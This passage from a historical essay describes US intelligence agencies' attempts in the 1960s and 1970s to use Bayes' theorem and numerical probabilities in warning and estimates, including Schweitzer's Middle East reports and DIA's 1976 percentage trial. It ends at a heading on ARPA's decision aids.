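By mid-September, the model's odds against missiles in Cuba had fallen to 3 to 1. By the end of the first week of October they were even, though photographs had not yet confirmed the missiles. Smith (2007) recalls in *The Perils of Analysis* that the real estimate, issued on 19 September, was that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic offensive weapons in Cuba. The model's odds on that date were therefore consistent with the estimate, but they were moving quickly towards the hypothesis the estimators had rejected.

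That movement is more informative than the odds themselves. Zlotnick counted events rather than reports, so that a hundred accounts of one event would not outweigh a more important event that only one source had noticed. This left too few items of evidence to outweigh the choice of starting odds. The evidence up to October multiplied the odds by ten, which would have moved an analyst from 100 to 1 against to 10 to 1 against, or from 3 to 1 against to better than 3 to 1 in favour. Zlotnick suggested that the analyst might do best to report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds.

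The people who did all of this knew that the missiles had been there. Zlotnick wrote in a 1970 conference paper, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, that the ratios in such an exercise must reflect how analysts read the evidence at the time, which the researcher has to recover from their old studies. Nobody can verify that the researcher has done this correctly, and hindsight may have affected which items the researcher picked out of the files. A re-analysis can show that a defensible set of numbers leads to a particular conclusion, and which items that conclusion depends on, but not that analysts in 1962 would have supplied those numbers. Studying a crisis chosen because it ended in surprise also can't show how often the same method would have raised false alarms in quieter years.

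Testing the method on current events avoids hindsight, but Zlotnick saw that it would be very slow. In most weeks the situation does not change, so a method that always predicts no change will usually be right. Warning staffs care about the rare exceptions, and nobody can pick those out in advance. A fair comparison would need more than a few surprises to show which method did better on average, and catching even a few would take many live tests.

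### Evidence that did not fit the formula

The tests also revealed difficulties that the poker-chip experiments had avoided. Unlike a draw of poker chips, evidence about a government's policy goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed these assurances would not treat them as permanent, so he would have to keep reconsidering items the computer had already counted.

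President Kennedy's public warnings against putting missiles in Cuba raised a different problem. Kennedy presumably hoped to deter the shipment, in which case the warnings should lower the odds that missiles were on the way. But an analyst applying the theorem mechanically would raise the odds, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to issue a warning if missiles were coming. Zlotnick's solution was to ask the analyst what even odds would become after such a warning, and to enter the answer as the likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is correct, but the analyst is again judging the hypothesis directly, which PIP was supposed to make unnecessary.

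Zlotnick's most damaging example for strategic warning is a large power threatening a small neighbour. By the time its troops move towards the border, weeks of threats and military alerts have already persuaded the analyst that the large power is applying extreme pressure. The analyst must still judge whether it will invade or is only trying to frighten its neighbour, and troop movements are almost as probable in the second case as in the first. Their likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the calculated probability of invasion barely changes when a commander most needs it to. In retrospect, the same movements look like strong evidence of invasion.

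Doubtful reports make the reasoning circular. An analyst who doubts that Moscow would send missiles to Cuba will also doubt a refugee who says he saw one, and will rate the report as unreliable for that reason. In the Cuban case, Zlotnick did not rate the refugees' reliability. He asked only how much more probable such unconfirmed stories would be if missiles were coming than if they were not.

He pointed out that ordinary analysis has the same problems. But that means much of what goes wrong in intelligence happens before anyone combines the evidence, and a better way of combining it will not prevent those errors. Zlotnick proposed using the theorem as a cross-check. Analysts would run the calculation several times with different numbers, and rethink the problem if a reasonable set of numbers gave a result that contradicted what they had written.

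### Six analysts and a war that did not happen

The CIA also tested Bayesian analysis on a current crisis. In August 1969, after months of tension between the Soviet Union and China, several intelligence officers warned that a major Soviet attack was probable within a month. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (Fisk, 1972) describes how six senior analysts from six CIA offices followed the question through September, using both their ordinary judgment and a Bayesian calculation.

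On 30 August, each analyst stated a probability of attack. From 5 September they met weekly. Each first gave a new probability in the usual way, then listed the past week's events that had affected their opinion, for example that the Soviet army had not called up reservists. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates, such as a Soviet "diplomatic probe" and a "war-related contact" that were the same event. Some analysts disputed whether certain events had happened, so they also estimated the probability that those events had occurred. They then estimated how probable each event would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. A modified form of Bayes' theorem turned these numbers into a second probability of attack, which became the starting point for the next week's calculation.

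| Analyst | Probability of attack on 30 August | Bayesian figures compared with the analyst's own |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | Lower throughout |
| B | 0.85 | Higher throughout |
| C | 0.40 | Lower throughout |
| D | 0.25 | Lower throughout |
| E | 0.35 | Lower throughout |
| F | 0.20 | Lower throughout |

The Soviet Union did not attack, so the calculation was closer to the truth than their own judgment for five of the six. The exception was B, who had started out the most alarmed, and the formula left his probability higher than his own judgment did. The result is weak evidence for the method because all six were judging the same month, which gives the experiment only one outcome. Simply halving everyone's probability would have improved on all six judgments, including B's.

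The analysts' opening figures may also have differed partly because they understood the question differently. Fisk describes the hypothesis in one place as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, in another as a major attack, and under his table as a nuclear attack. These events have different probabilities.

Fisk valued the method more as "a kind of accounting system" than as a forecasting tool, and did not claim that it improved forecasts. Before the experiment, analysts who disagreed would accuse one another of ignoring crucial facts, with no record to settle the matter. Now anyone could see that B had treated the Soviet premier Kosygin's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while E had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Analysts C and E both wrote that the meetings had produced exchanges between offices that would otherwise have taken place only between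 pairs of analysts, or not at all. These benefits are plausible, but they came from writing down and discussing the evidence, and the analysts could have had most of them without Bayes' theorem.

### Colby's methodology staffs

Until 1972 the work depended on a few interested people. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), a history by a long-serving intelligence analyst, attributes the pressure for a larger effort to Andrew Marshall of the National Security Council staff. In May 1972 Marshall told a CIA seminar that there was a "total lack of R and D on intelligence analysis". His superior, Henry Kissinger, thought of policy as a series of complicated bets and wanted intelligence to supply the odds. Marshall commissioned three experimental assessments with numerical probabilities for Kissinger, who found them interesting but "still in very elementary style".

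That September, a member of the staff that reviewed intelligence reports for the CIA's director admitted that the new techniques had made very little progress. Analysts did not believe that the techniques suited their problems, and they feared that readers would not understand the results. The possible remedies were to wait for the older managers to retire, or to have analysts and technical specialists work together on a current problem and publicise the result. The staff member thought that only a visible success would overcome the inertia.

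Heuer (1978) recalls in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* that William Colby, who became the CIA's director in 1973, told the agency to experiment with unconventional methods of political analysis. In the summer and autumn of that year, small methodology staffs started work in the two offices that dealt mainly with politics. At Colby's suggestion, their first major project was to make Bayesian estimates of the chance of military attack.

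### How the Middle East reports worked

One of the two was the Office of Political Research, which from 1974 issued three series of Bayesian reports, on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, on war between the Soviet Union and China, and on war between Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976) explains the procedure using the third series, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976 and which he considered the hardest.

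The organisers first chose four scenarios for the next 30 days: Syria was planning a major attack on Israel, alone or with other Arab states; Israel was planning to attack one or more Arab states; Egypt was planning to disavow its disengagement agreement; or none of the three was planning major hostilities. Each analyst gave the scenarios probabilities that added up to 1, usually with 0.7 to 0.95 on no major hostilities. Schweitzer admitted that the scenarios might overlap, since Egypt could disavow its agreement while Syria attacked, but the calculation treated them as mutually exclusive.

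On the first day of each round, every analyst submitted a sentence or two on each relevant item seen since the last report, with its date and source. The analysts drew on different material, from propaganda to photographs, and their lists overlapped surprisingly little. A coordinator combined the lists that day and sent everyone the result without saying who had submitted what. By the following day, each analyst, working alone, had estimated how probable each item was under each scenario. Analysts could skip items they thought irrelevant, and if two seemed to overlap, they rated only one. The organisers had adapted this part from Delphi, a RAND Corporation technique for collecting expert opinions anonymously and in rounds. Schweitzer gave it as much credit as Bayes' theorem for the project's success.

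The coordinator then ran the formula separately on each analyst's numbers. Schweitzer's worked example has only two hypotheses and an analyst who puts the probability that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria at 0.1. The Israeli finance minister says on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges that he would say this with probability 0.99 if Israel were planning an offensive and 0.8 if it were not:

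revised probability = (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.12

One such remark barely changes the probability, but ten independent items of the same strength would raise it to 0.48. The result therefore depends heavily on whether analysts notice that several ministers are repeating the same government line.

The figures of 0.99 and 0.8 also cannot be taken literally, because no particular sentence is 80 percent certain to come up on the radio. The CIA had gone back to the method that Edwards's group had abandoned in favour of ratios. The method still worked to some extent, presumably because analysts chose two numbers whose ratio seemed right to them.

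Mapmaking and printing took two more days, so readers received a report that was at least three days old. It contained a line chart of the probabilities with the range of disagreement around the central figure, the full list of evidence, and a paragraph or two on the main trends. It also listed the participants by name, which pleased analysts who normally worked anonymously. In the early studies, each analyst's name appeared beside his own Bayesian line, and a few analysts adjusted their numbers to get the line they wanted. The organisers then removed the names from that chart and added a second chart, where analysts could give a hunch on a related question under their own names. Schweitzer reported that this almost entirely stopped the manipulation.

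### Schweitzer's own assessment

Schweitzer thought the method extracted more from the evidence, because many small items could outweigh one dramatic report. It made analysts consider how well the facts fitted explanations they did not favour, and it often narrowed a general dispute to a disagreement about particular items. The calculated probabilities moved away from 50-50 sooner and further than the analysts' own opinions did. This unsettled the analysts at first, though most later said they had come to agree with the result. Managers were also reassured that a team was watching the question. Readers liked the reports, but Schweitzer suspected that much of this success was due to their brevity and charts rather than the validity of the technique.

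He also acknowledged the method's limits. The question had to divide into a few distinct outcomes, which ruled out topics such as the future pattern of relations in the Middle East. There had to be plenty of evidence, and the event had to require visible preparation. With so many analysts, and with maps to print, the procedure was too cumbersome for a crisis. A few participants needed constant retraining in the use of probabilities. The coordinators also had to account for the absence of news, since reports describe events and seldom mention that nothing has changed. When this seemed important, they added an item for the probability that only the listed events would occur under each scenario.

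The 30-day window brought back Zlotnick's problem of ageing evidence. The coordinators dropped older items and recalculated from the analysts' original intuitive probabilities, which they updated from time to time. This was a sensible fix, but it meant that the procedure continued to rely on direct opinion about the chance of war, which it was supposed to replace.

The method's accuracy remained unknown because none of the wars in question broke out while a series was running. The Vietnam study covered the dry season of 1974, a year before South Vietnam collapsed. Schweitzer wrote that the studies had "successfully predicted non-events", but he also said that the technique's predictive value would be hard to know until a war occurred during one of the exercises. His evidence that the formula did better than the analysts is that it moved towards a strong probability of peace earlier than they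 did. Fisk had found much the same for five of his six analysts. Both findings are weak evidence of accuracy, because when the outcome is always peace, whichever method lowers the probability of war fastest looks best.

Schweitzer thought the theorem was a perfect fit for another intelligence problem, identifying military units from aerial photographs when some of their typical equipment is often missing. In his example, a group of ten tanks might be visible with probability 0.9 if the unit is a motorised rifle battalion, but only 0.1 if it is infantry. Analysts guessed the first such figures, and studies of known units later supplemented them. The studies gave photo interpreters a source of likelihood ratios other than their own judgment, but nobody could give political analysts a similar source for an Israeli minister's remarks.

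### From handbook to division

In June 1975, the Office of Political Research published a *Handbook of Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* to share its experience with other offices and encourage them to use the technique properly. The handbook warned against treating the numbers as more precise than they were, and Schweitzer repeated the warning. According to Marchio, the CIA also supported the effort with a newsletter that explained new methods to analysts, a glossary of about 500 terms and 100 techniques, and a week on the methods in its Senior Seminar.

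In December 1976, a reorganisation merged the two methodology staffs into the Methods and Forecasting Division of the Office of Regional and Political Analysis, with Richards Heuer as its chief. The division was unusual because it sent its reports through the same channels as other intelligence, whereas the State and Defense Departments usually contracted out quantitative political research. Bayesian analysis was by now one method among many. The division's staff also tested whether a political scientist's theory of violence, with 18 variables for each significant group, could predict unrest in Argentina, Ethiopia and Thailand. The results were mixed. Country analysts were more enthusiastic about cross-impact analysis, which they tried on Rhodesia. Experts estimate the probabilities of several events and how much each would affect the others, and a computer works out the consequences.

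Heuer reports that these analysts typically began anywhere from sceptical to hostile, and afterwards said that the project had been interesting and well worth doing. In the early days, it helped a great deal that the staff could say the director liked their work. Favourable comments after the event are weak evidence, because people who have spent weeks on a project seldom call it a waste of time. A better test is whether the analysts used the method again on their own. Heuer accepted that standard, writing that the mere survival of his division was a "conservative measure of success" and that the true test was how far it changed the habits of other analysts. By that test, its success had been "more modest than we might hope".

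He thought the main obstacle was the difference between academic and government work. His staff at first believed critics who said the CIA was ignoring techniques already routine in universities, but they soon found that few proven methods were ready to use. A scholar can choose a question for which data exist and leave out whatever he cannot measure, but an intelligence analyst has to answer the question policymakers ask. That question is often new, the answer is often due by a deadline, and the readers will not put up with technical language. Scholars look for what military coups have in common, while the analyst must explain the October 1976 coup in Thailand and what it means for that country.

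Country specialists therefore suspected the methodologists of changing the question to suit the method. They also disliked statistics that made them set aside most of what they knew about a country. These objections explain why methods for finding general patterns in large data sets were poorly received, but they fit Bayesian analysis less well. Schweitzer's procedure dealt with single events and relied on the specialists' own judgment. Heuer had come to prefer techniques like this for tracing the consequences of expert opinion and making assumptions explicit. Other analysts still did not adopt Schweitzer's procedure, so something besides the methods' academic origin must have held it back.

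### The agency's verdicts

Several official assessments cite the extra work. In November 1975, the director's staff published a survey of new analytical methods across the intelligence agencies, which also appeared in the CIA's *Review of National Intelligence*. According to Marchio, its compilers thought it was too early to judge most of the methods because their use was still experimental, "and appropriately so". Interest varied from office to office, partly because some subjects were easier to quantify than others. The compilers also saw that asking busy analysts to use the methods would add to their load, but leaving the work to specialists might make it sterile.

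Criticism was harsher by the following August, when CIA staff met to discuss problems in the analytical directorate. They described a wide gap between the new methods and everyday analysis. They said the directorate had investigated many techniques but had not put them into "serious and sustained use", and that many were little more than "showpieces". A speaker at another seminar that year complained of "100 pounds of methodology and one-half ounce of applications".

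The CIA's *Development of Analytic Techniques* (1977), a memorandum written eight months after the "showpieces" complaint, nevertheless called this work a high priority for several years. The two descriptions are compatible, because the memorandum begins with the offices for strategic and economic research, and Heuer too considered the CIA innovative in fields such as modelling Soviet defence spending. But the new methods failed to spread in political analysis.

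In 1980, the agency's Science and Technology Advisory Panel and representatives of several CIA offices reviewed the whole effort. They found that political analysts generally knew about quantitative methods but made little use of them, partly because the agency valued current reporting so highly. Analysts had no common language for describing how they worked. Nobody was responsible for making sure new methods were developed, and the panel expected the "largely haphazard approach" to continue unless management changed this. Colby had left in 1976, and no later director appears to have pushed the methods as he did. Decades later, Heuer wrote that his division had done good quantitative work but that, as far as he could tell, "it did not lead to any long-term change in analytic methods".

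Marchio adds that the methods required training and more information than analysts normally had, and that most analysts remained unconvinced. The staff member who wrote in 1972 that only a visible success would overcome the inertia was probably right about the main difficulty. For the Bayesian reports, such a success would have meant warning of a real attack while other analysts still doubted it. No attack came, so the reports were never tested in this way. Instead, analysts saw a procedure that took a team several days, after which the team usually concluded that there would be no war. The methodologists ran the procedure themselves throughout the long trial, and it never came into routine use.

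One numerical method, a computer program called POLICON, lasted longer at the CIA. It was based on expected utility, which is expected value with outcomes measured by how much someone wants them. The agency issued a users' guide in 1986 and presented the program as a way for country specialists to assess complex situations quickly and consistently. Stanley Feder, the CIA analyst who developed it, says he tested it more than 1,200 times during his career at the agency. Even if that figure is too high, the agency was clearly willing to try numerical political analysis. But Feder was counting his own tests, which does not show that other analysts used the program without him. Stephen Marrin, a CIA analyst in the late 1990s, recalled that nobody he knew there used quantitative methods or special software, except perhaps the economists.

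## The Defense Intelligence Agency's experiment with percentages, 1976

In January 1976, while the CIA's methodologists were collecting conditional probabilities from teams of analysts, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began to put percentages in ordinary reports, beside judgments they would previously have called "probable" or "unlikely". They used no formula or computer. This barely counts as a decision aid, since analysts gave the percentages to readers without further calculation, but every method that calculates with probabilities needs analysts who are willing to state them.

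### Kent's scale

Sherman Kent headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the government's most authoritative forecasts. One of these, in 1951, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the chairman had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

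His remedy was to tie a few phrases to ranges of numbers. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reprints the scale. By 1975 DIA was printing a similar table inside the cover of its estimates.

| Kent, 1964 | Percent | DIA, 1975 | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99 | Near certainty | 90–99 |
| Probable | 63–87 | Probable | 60–90 |
| Chances about even | 40–60 | Even chance | 40–60 |
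| Probably not | 20–40 | Improbable | 10–40 |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12 | Near impossibility | 1–10 |

Kent called the people who wanted fixed meanings "mathematicians" and those who resisted the idea "poets". The poets thought giving a number would imply a precision nobody had. Kent sided with the mathematicians, but his scale was a compromise, because analysts would still write words and readers would look up what they meant.

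A reader who does not look up the percentages behind the words can make a serious mistake. In the warning example, calling an alert has a lower average loss than doing nothing once the probability of attack passes one in six. Kent's "probably not" covers 20 to 40 percent, so a commander who hears that an attack will probably not happen should still call the alert, though few people would conclude this from the words alone. At 30 percent, the average loss is 30 for doing nothing and 22 for an alert.

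Lewis Lapham, who ran the CIA's Office of Political Research, wrote in a 1975 letter that "despite heroic efforts" Kent had not entirely succeeded in getting his scheme accepted. The letter is among the correspondence in the CIA's *Stating Uncertainties in Intelligence Estimates* (1975).

### Two authors and one ceasefire

In the early 1970s, Kelly and Peterson made the same discovery as Kent at another intelligence agency, which Fischer and colleagues do not name. Analysts there were reluctant to use numbers. Kelly and Peterson asked those who had written estimates together what probability their text expressed. Two of them had written, "The ceasefire is holding but it could be broken in the next week." One meant a 0.30 chance that the ceasefire would collapse and the other meant 0.80, and neither had known that they disagreed.

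Fischer and his co-authors chose this as a particularly surprising case, so most of the gaps were presumably smaller. The analysts also felt uneasy about how precise their figures looked, but an error of five points hardly matters when two people who wrote a sentence together are 50 points apart. The exercise could not show who was right about the ceasefire, but it did persuade the analysts to support numerical probabilities, which was its purpose. Fischer and his colleagues thought Kelly and Peterson succeeded because they were trying to give analysts a working tool rather than validate PIP.

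Likelihood ratios were much less popular with the same analysts, who found them very hard to judge, partly because evidence in their field can help to cause the event it points to. Extra troops on the border between China and the Soviet Union may be a sign of planned war, but they may also provoke incidents that start an unplanned one. An analyst can allow for both possibilities when estimating the probability of war directly. For such direct estimates, Kelly and Peterson came to prefer a scale marked in both odds and probabilities, with logarithmic spacing that leaves room to separate a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

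Numbers also made it possible to check the analysts' calibration. Peterson and Kelly did this in 1976 and found the forecasts quite realistic, with a slight tendency to overstate the chance that something would happen. Fischer and colleagues considered this natural in people whose job is to warn, since missing an event has worse consequences for them than raising a false alarm. The finding is encouraging, but the review gives no figures for it, and Kelly co-wrote both the study and the review. Calibration is also only part of accuracy. If crises occur in one month out of ten, an analyst who says "10 percent" every month is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which months are dangerous.

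### Betting odds for Kissinger

Pressure for numbers also came from Kissinger, who wanted betting odds but told Andrew Marshall that he could not describe the intelligence products he had in mind and would know them when he saw them. Marshall therefore commissioned three papers as samples for Kissinger to react to. One gave the probability of war between the Soviet Union and China in the next twelve months. The CIA wrote another on whether Panama would sign a canal treaty in 1973, and DIA wrote the third, on the chance of fighting in Cyprus. Marchio reports that each paper considered several outcomes and what might lead to them.

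DIA's paper used a Markov model, which describes a situation as being in one of several states and assigns a probability to each move between them. As an invented example, suppose that after a tense month in Cyprus, the probability of fighting the next month is 0.1, and that otherwise the tension continues. The chance of avoiding fighting for three months is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the chance of fighting within that time is about 0.27. A reader who thinks 0.1 is too low can change it and recalculate the result. Kissinger wrote comments in the margins of all three papers and seems to have liked this one best.

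In June 1973 Marshall sent senior intelligence officials a memorandum on "Displaying Uncertainty to Decisionmakers", with a RAND paper on ways to do it. He called the existing methods unsatisfactory. An official on the staff that reviewed intelligence products replied that people had been discussing the matter for more than ten years and that the experiments were "not thus far impressive". Marshall left for the Pentagon later that year.

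### The Pentagon's complaints

By then the Defense Department had become the most persistent critic. In December 1973 Albert Hall, the assistant secretary for intelligence, told Colby that the agencies had to quantify the uncertainty in their estimates better. His examples were the payload and accuracy of Soviet missiles. In June 1974 DIA's director, Vice Admiral Vincent de Poix, proposed that his agency lead a study of the problem across all the agencies. Colby encouraged DIA to continue its own work but did not want a new body with so broad a task.

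Robert Ellsworth, the assistant secretary for international security affairs, extended the complaint to all political and military judgments. He could raise it through the National Security Council Intelligence Committee, which President Nixon had created in November 1971 so that the users of intelligence could say what they needed. The committee itself did little. Kissinger chaired its first meeting that December, and the one planned for November 1972 never took place. But in October 1974 Colby's staff rebuilt its working group around users of intelligence, including Ellsworth. At the next session Ellsworth said that readers were uneasy about receiving "unqualified conclusions" and ought to know how uncertain those conclusions were.

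His assistant Anthony Cordesman followed this up in May 1975 with a long list of failings in intelligence reports. He wrote that they hid the limits of their evidence in footnotes and mixed conclusions drawn from intelligence with views that merely seemed reasonable. They often gave neither a numerical estimate of uncertainty nor a range. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, arranged briefings for the working group on confidence levels in arms control and warning. The group's members told him that the briefings supplied only "30-40 percent" of the answer, and asked about softer subjects such as political judgments.

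Wilson passed the request to the CIA in July. Lapham answered that another review of past attempts would be "a pretty sterile exercise". He said his office was testing new forecasting techniques from industry that might eventually help, but that adapting such techniques generally took "more time and sweat than originally thought". Ellsworth wanted to know how sure the analysts were, but the CIA offered only research, and DIA went ahead without waiting for better techniques.

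### The trial and the survey

DIA's leaders were unusually receptive. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, its director until the end of 1975, had worked under Kent and put the table of phrases inside the agency's estimates. Wilson, who became director in May 1976, credited him with the idea for the trial. Both men were frustrated by the usual vocabulary and thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. But the August 1976 issue of the *Review of National Intelligence*, produced by the Intelligence Community Staff for the director of central intelligence, traces the first push for the trial to the Pentagon, mainly to Ellsworth, who had become deputy secretary of defense.

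The trial began in January 1976 in selected Defense Intelligence Notices, the agency's short reports on current events, and in some of its longer appraisals and estimates. Analysts added a percentage for the probability that a judgment was correct and a letter for their confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium and C for low. An analyst with excellent sources on a government that had not made up its mind, for example, might rate its next move at 50 percent with an A. A reader would then know that more reports from the same sources were unlikely to settle the question.

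At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of the notices whether the marks were useful, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages. They said the numbers increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgment, and made briefings based on DIA material more credible. Respondents showed little enthusiasm for the letters. A few wanted all the marks at the end of the article so that the text would read more smoothly. As a group, the respondents thought such marks most useful in reports on current events, less useful in long-range estimates, and least useful in reference material.

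The survey was thin support for a permanent change. Only 17 percent of the readers answered, and those who cared about the subject were probably the most likely to respond. A majority of the 128 respondents could be as few as 65 people, less than 9 percent of those DIA had asked. DIA also asked only how readers felt about the numbers and did not test whether they understood the reports better or made different decisions. Greater confidence in DIA's judgment is a benefit only if the judgment deserves it, and is otherwise evidence that the numbers mislead readers.

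In July 1976 DIA decided to give percentages for all major judgments and projections in the notices and to drop the letters. It also planned to try similar procedures in more of its estimates and in its lists of enemy forces. Two schools began preparing courses for its staff on assessing and expressing uncertainty. By early 1979, 210 people, including 134 from DIA, had completed one of these courses, on statistics for analysts and managers. One of the 44 CIA graduates returned to an office that did political analysis and found no support for using anything he had learned.

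The percentages had now moved from a trial into routine use, which the CIA's Bayesian reports never did. It is less clear how long this lasted. Marchio, drawing on interviews he held in 2014, says that it continued at least through August 1977 and probably in some form for two more years. The first date rests on the memory of Wilson, who left the agency that month, so it may only mark the end of what he could know. The second comes from Don Mathis, an analyst who had written the notices. Documents from the period give these dates some support. In May 1978 the White House budget office reported that officials in the Pentagon's international security office had singled out DIA's "use of quantitative confidence statements" for praise.

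### Why the percentages disappeared

Marchio found no document explaining why DIA stopped. He lists several likely reasons. The events behind most of them are well documented, but he inferred their effect on the decision.

He gives most weight to the loss of sponsors. President Ford abolished the National Security Council Intelligence Committee in February 1976, Ellsworth left office in January 1977, and Wilson retired that August. The committee's abolition fits this explanation poorly, because the trial was still running and DIA extended the use of percentages five months later. At most, the abolition removed pressure that would have mattered afterwards. Wilson's departure fits better. When a paper on the subject was proposed in 1975, his successor, Lieutenant General Eugene Tighe, doubted that stating uncertainties explicitly "could be done or would be useful". Yet Tighe had also been acting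 director when the trial began, and there is no record that he ordered its end.

Many readers may not have missed the numbers. In April 1977 the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published a report based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence. The interviewees showed little concern about words such as "probably", even though they admitted reading them differently. None of them mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow. This is good evidence about why other agencies did not copy DIA, but it is weaker evidence about DIA itself. The interviews were about national estimates, for which DIA's own readers had also thought numbers less useful, and the Pentagon's praise came a year after the report.

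Mathis recalled that percentages "did not always work well". He blamed poor training in some cases, and the agency's failure to consistently track whether its judgments proved correct. His is the only explanation from someone who had to produce the numbers, and it is persuasive, although he gave it almost forty years later. Abbot Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, admitted that audiences always asked him for the estimators' score and that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing". Part of the difficulty is that nobody can say whether "could be broken" was right. With percentages, DIA could have counted how many of its 70 percent judgments came true. Because it did not do this consistently, its analysts could not learn from their errors, and when the sponsors left, nobody had a record of accuracy to defend the practice with.

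In the late 1970s, congressional investigations, budget cuts and crises in Iran and Afghanistan also drew the agencies' attention away from reforms like this one. But these pressures affected every project of the period, including those that survived, so they explain little about why this one didn't. The remaining reason on Marchio's list is the poets' old objection, which several DIA analysts raised during the trial.

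### Do numbers claim too much?

According to the account of the trial in the *Review of National Intelligence*, these analysts warned that a percentage could suggest to some readers "a degree of precision not justified by the data at hand", or by a hunch about the future. The claim that this warning helped to end the practice is again an inference.

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* had already set out both sides of this argument. Critics said that analysts are verbal people who find it extremely hard to express a belief as exactly as a number implies. Supporters answered that people have always quantified their opinions when they offered or accepted bets. That reply shows that people can produce numbers, but not that the numbers are useful. The ceasefire sentence is a better answer to the critics. Its two writers avoided false precision, so neither they nor their readers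 knew that one of them thought a collapse unlikely and the other thought it probable.

Experiments can settle whether the extra precision contains information. Suppose that events an analyst rates at 60 percent happen 60 percent of the time, and those rated at 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. If an editor replaces both figures with "probable", and readers take this to mean 70 percent, every judgment is ten points off. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With equal numbers of both judgments, the average error rises from 0.20 to 0.21. If the analyst's 60s and 80s came true equally often, merging them would lose no information.

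Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and four colleagues made this comparison in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using nearly 900,000 forecasts from a contest on world events. They rounded the forecasts to match common verbal scales, including one that US intelligence analysts use, and accuracy consistently fell. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the near future. The forecasters' finer distinctions therefore made their forecasts more accurate, at least on questions with a clear answer and a deadline. Many judgments in an intelligence report have neither, and an analyst would first have to rewrite them as checkable predictions.

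The DIA analysts worried about how readers would respond to percentages, and Friedman tested this too. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), he, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals descriptions of proposed actions, with the chances stated in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for more information. One would expect the opposite if percentages gave people false certainty. However, the choices were hypothetical, and a busy official may read a real report less carefully.

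The experiments also showed that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, a danger the critics had mostly overlooked. The effect was greatest among those who judged worst. False precision is therefore at least as much a problem for the people who write the reports as for those who read them. The obvious remedies are training and regular scoring, but DIA provided only training.

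Analysts may also dislike numbers for a reason they are less likely to state. Fischer and colleagues noticed that intelligence analysts at a military headquarters were uncomfortable with the exact probabilities from a warning model they tried. The reviewers could not tell whether the analysts distrusted the model or missed the "maneuvering room" of verbal estimates. Over enough judgments, estimates such as "30 percent" can be checked and shown to be wrong, whereas a statement that a ceasefire could be broken is right whatever happens.

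### The scale in Directive 203

Some estimates still used numbers after DIA gave them up. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme defined five levels of probability, from "very low" (under 10 percent) to "very high" (over 90), and at least four national estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave percentages or betting odds. But in 1982 a senior intelligence officer, sending Kent's article to a colleague, remarked that the "poets", Kent's term for those who resisted numerical odds, seemed to be on top again.

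The false estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction reopened the question. In 2005 a presidential commission told the intelligence agencies to develop routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. Later that year, national estimates began to include a page headed "What We Mean When We Say", which arranged phrases from "remote" to "almost certainly" along a line without numbers. The page also defined high, moderate and low confidence, largely by the quality of the information. These levels closely resembled the A, B and C ratings that DIA had dropped in 1976 because readers did not care for them. Mark Lowenthal, the CIA official who had asked for such a page, thought it was an intellectual success but wondered whether policymakers ever read it.

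Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis in all US intelligence agencies, first appeared in 2007. Officials drafted rules for expressing uncertainty in that year and the next, but never approved them. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council recommended numerical probabilities wherever possible, arguing that without them nobody could evaluate analysts' accuracy over time. The revised directive of January 2015 finally included a common scale:

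| Phrase | Percent |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 |
| Likely | 55–80 |
| Very likely | 80–95 |
| Almost certain | 95–99 |

Analysts may use either the phrases or numbers. This is Kent's compromise with official authority and no gaps between the ranges. One author could no longer mean 30 percent and the other 80 percent by the same phrase, as happened with the ceasefire sentence. A smaller ambiguity remains and can still affect a decision. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent, so the commander in the warning example, who should call an alert above one in six, could not tell from the phrase whether to call one.

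In September 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issues the directive, was considering a second revision. A major part of it was how to express uncertainty, and one option was to show degrees of uncertainty with colour and shading. Marchio's history, published in spring 2026, reports no new version and describes the old dispute over whether to use words or numbers as still open.

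## ARPA's computer aids at a military headquarters, 1972 to about 1980

ARPA's Advanced Decision Technology Program was more ambitious than DIA's percentages, which needed no equipment and took little of an analyst's time. It started with research and case studies, and by the end of 1976 staff officers in Europe were using its portable computers to analyse their own decisions. Its stated purpose was to transfer decision methods to military users, so it is a direct test of whether the methods could work without their inventors.

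### Money and people

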